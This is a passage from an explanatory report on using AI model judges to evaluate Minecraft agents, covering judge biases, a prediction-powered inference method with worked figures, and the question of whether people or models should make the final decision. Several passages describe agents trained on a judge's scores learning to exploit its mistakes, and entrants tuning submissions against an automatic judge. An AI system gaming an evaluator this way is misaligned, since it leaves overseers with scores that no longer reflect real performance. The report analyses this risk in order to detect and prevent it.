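These biases become more serious when developers use the judge to choose between agents. If a model judge compares 20 equally good versions of an agent with the same opponent in 100 matches each, the best version will appear to win about 59% by chance, even if every version would win half its matches in the long run. A fresh set of matches would correct for this kind of luck.

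New matches do not correct a preference in the judge. If the judge gives higher scores to long tours of finished houses, versions with long tours will win again in the second set. If the judge's scores across versions have a correlation of 0.5 with the scores people would give, the version the judge picks will, on average, be only half as many standard deviations above the mean in people's scores as in the judge's.

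Training can exploit more of a judge's mistakes than selection can. A developer who selects from 20 versions can exploit only mistakes that one of them happens to trigger. An agent that trains for millions of steps can find behaviour that nobody had seen when the researchers checked the judge against people. Zheng and colleagues describe how MCU's software can already use the judge's scores as rewards for reinforcement learning. That makes it easy to train on tasks without a reward function, but the 84% was measured on recordings from agents that had not trained on this judge's scores.

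Diao and colleagues advise against trusting a single model verdict as a training reward. They recommend using only verdicts with a clear margin, agreement among several panels, or human checks. Requiring a margin is sensible but limits what the agent can learn, because its later versions tend to differ less, so most verdicts will be too close to use. Asking several models helps only if they make different mistakes. In RealityBench, the majority verdict of all 26 models had an F1 of 0.60 and cost $322, while the best single model had an F1 of 0.61 and cost $30.

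Regular human checks can show when an agent has started to exploit the model judge. If people and the judge agree on 75 of 100 randomly chosen matches before training and 60 afterwards, the drop is more than twice its standard error, and the developer should look at the matches where they disagree. A drop of 5 points would be too small to detect with 100 matches.

### Correcting many model verdicts with a few human ones

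Researchers can combine a small number of reliable human answers with a large number of doubtful model verdicts, using a method called prediction-powered inference. People judge a random sample of the matches, and the model judges the same sample and many more. By comparing the two sets of verdicts on the sample, the researcher estimates how far the model leans towards one agent, then subtracts that error from the model's average over the larger set.

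To estimate how often people would prefer agent A to agent B, the formula is

estimate = H + λ × (M − S)

H is the share of sampled matches that people gave to A, S is the share of those same matches that the model gave to A, and M is the share of the other matches that the model gave to A. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much the model's verdicts count. A draw can count as half a win.

Suppose people give A 54 of 100 matches and the model gives A 60 of the same 100. In 1,000 further matches, the model gives A 57%. With λ = 0.45, the estimate is 54 + 0.45 × (57 − 60), or about 52.6%. The model seems to favour A by about 6 points, but this bias affects both model percentages and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. The estimate is below 54% because the model's results suggest that the 100 sampled matches were slightly more favourable to A than usual.

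How much this improves precision depends on the correlation r between human and model verdicts. With evenly matched agents and no draws, r = 2a − 1, where a is the share of matches on which the model and the person agree. With n human answers and N further model verdicts, the best weight is

λ = r / (1 + n/N)

and the variance of the estimate, compared with using the human answers alone, falls to

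1 − r² / (1 + n/N)

Dividing n by this fraction gives the number of human answers that would be equally precise on their own. With 100 human answers and 1,000 further model verdicts, 75% agreement gives r = 0.5 and a fraction of 1 − 0.25/1.1 = 0.773, so the combined estimate is as precise as one from about 129 human answers. At 90% agreement, r is 0.8 and the fraction is 0.418, so the estimate is as precise as one from about 240.

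| Agreement with people | Best weight λ | 100 human answers are worth | Worth if the model's verdicts count in full (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 0.24 | 107 | 63 |
| 75% | 0.45 | 129 | 91 |
| 90% | 0.73 | 239 | 200 |

As the last column shows, giving a mediocre model full weight makes the estimate worse than ignoring the model, because its random mistakes in the small sample add more noise than the large set removes. With 100 human verdicts and 1,000 model verdicts, full weight helps only if the model agrees with people more than 77.5% of the time.

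Adding more model verdicts soon stops helping. Even with an unlimited number, the 100 human answers would be only as informative as 133 human answers if the model agrees with people 75% of the time, or 278 if it agrees 90% of the time. On close matches like those in VibeVideoBench, where agreement was 63%, model verdicts add almost nothing.

Whether the method saves money depends on the model's price. At BASALT's 4.87 dollars per human answer, the 29 answers gained at 75% agreement are worth about 140 dollars, and the 139 gained at 90% are worth about 680. If a model comparison costs 60 cents, as MCU's cost ratio suggests, the 1,100 model verdicts cost 660 dollars. Paying for more human answers is therefore better unless agreement is near 90%. A small open model could lower that cost, since at the speed reported for PlaySuite's judge, one graphics processor could process the 2,200 five-minute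 recordings in about eight hours.

The human sample must be random. If the organiser sends people only the hard matches, or lets the software favour close pairs as BASALT's did, the model's errors in the sample will not represent its errors elsewhere. The organiser can correct for this with weights if they know how likely each match was to reach a person. The sample also needs enough comparisons for each agent, because a model may overrate one and underrate another. Each comparison involves two agents, so giving each of BASALT's 17 agents 100 human comparisons would take 850 answers, a little over a quarter of the 2022 total.

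A model judge may help most with new worlds, because collecting more answers about the same recordings doesn't cover them. The model could judge episodes from hundreds of new seeds while people check a random sample of them.

### Should people make the final decision?

Researchers working on Minecraft agents disagree about model judges. BEDD requires human judges for the final result, while MCU uses its automatic scores as the benchmark result. Milani and colleagues want automated evaluation during development and hope others will use their released comparisons to build it, but they say the aim is not to replace human evaluation.

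The best argument for human judges is that human judgment is the standard on a fuzzy task, so a model's score is useful only as far as it predicts what people would say. Someone has to collect human answers to test those predictions, and test them again when the agents change. Human judging is also affordable on four tasks, at about $1,750 for each added agent.

Human judges are also harder to exploit. Entrants can run an automatic judge themselves as often as they like and submit the version it scores highest, but they cannot do this with judges the organisers recruit after the deadline.

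For MCU, the best argument is breadth. Its main experiment ran four agents on 30 basic tasks with 30 seeds each, which makes 3,600 recordings. Covering all 3,452 tasks in the same way would produce about 414,000. Even if each recording appeared in only one human comparison, the judging would cost about a million dollars. (It would still cost roughly 125,000 with the model, at MCU's cost ratio.)

Testing many tasks can reveal failures that carefully judging a few would miss. GROOT, the strongest of the four agents, scored 0.85 for sleeping in a bed on an empty plain but 0.50 when the bed was inside a house, where it sometimes opened a chest or walked out. Each score is an average over ten seeds, and a judge does not need to be very accurate to detect a difference that large.

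Zheng and colleagues also argue that a single model judges by more consistent criteria than a changing crowd. BASALT's experience partly supports them, since the change of judges may explain some of the fall in draws between its two competitions. But a company can withdraw a model, and MCU's published results depend on one version of GPT-4o. An open model that researchers can store would avoid this problem. Consistency can also be a drawback, because one model may repeat the same mistake in every match, while the mistakes of 65 different people partly cancel out.

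The two positions suit different sizes of gap between agents, so they conflict less than they seem to. A model judge is good enough to show that an agent cannot find a bed indoors, but it would be a bad way to award BASALT's 2021 first prize, which depended on a lead of 0.06. Zheng and colleagues could keep their automatic scores and add a human check on the comparisons that matter most. For the four agents in their main experiment, 100 human answers for each of the six pairs would cost about $2,900 at BASALT's price.
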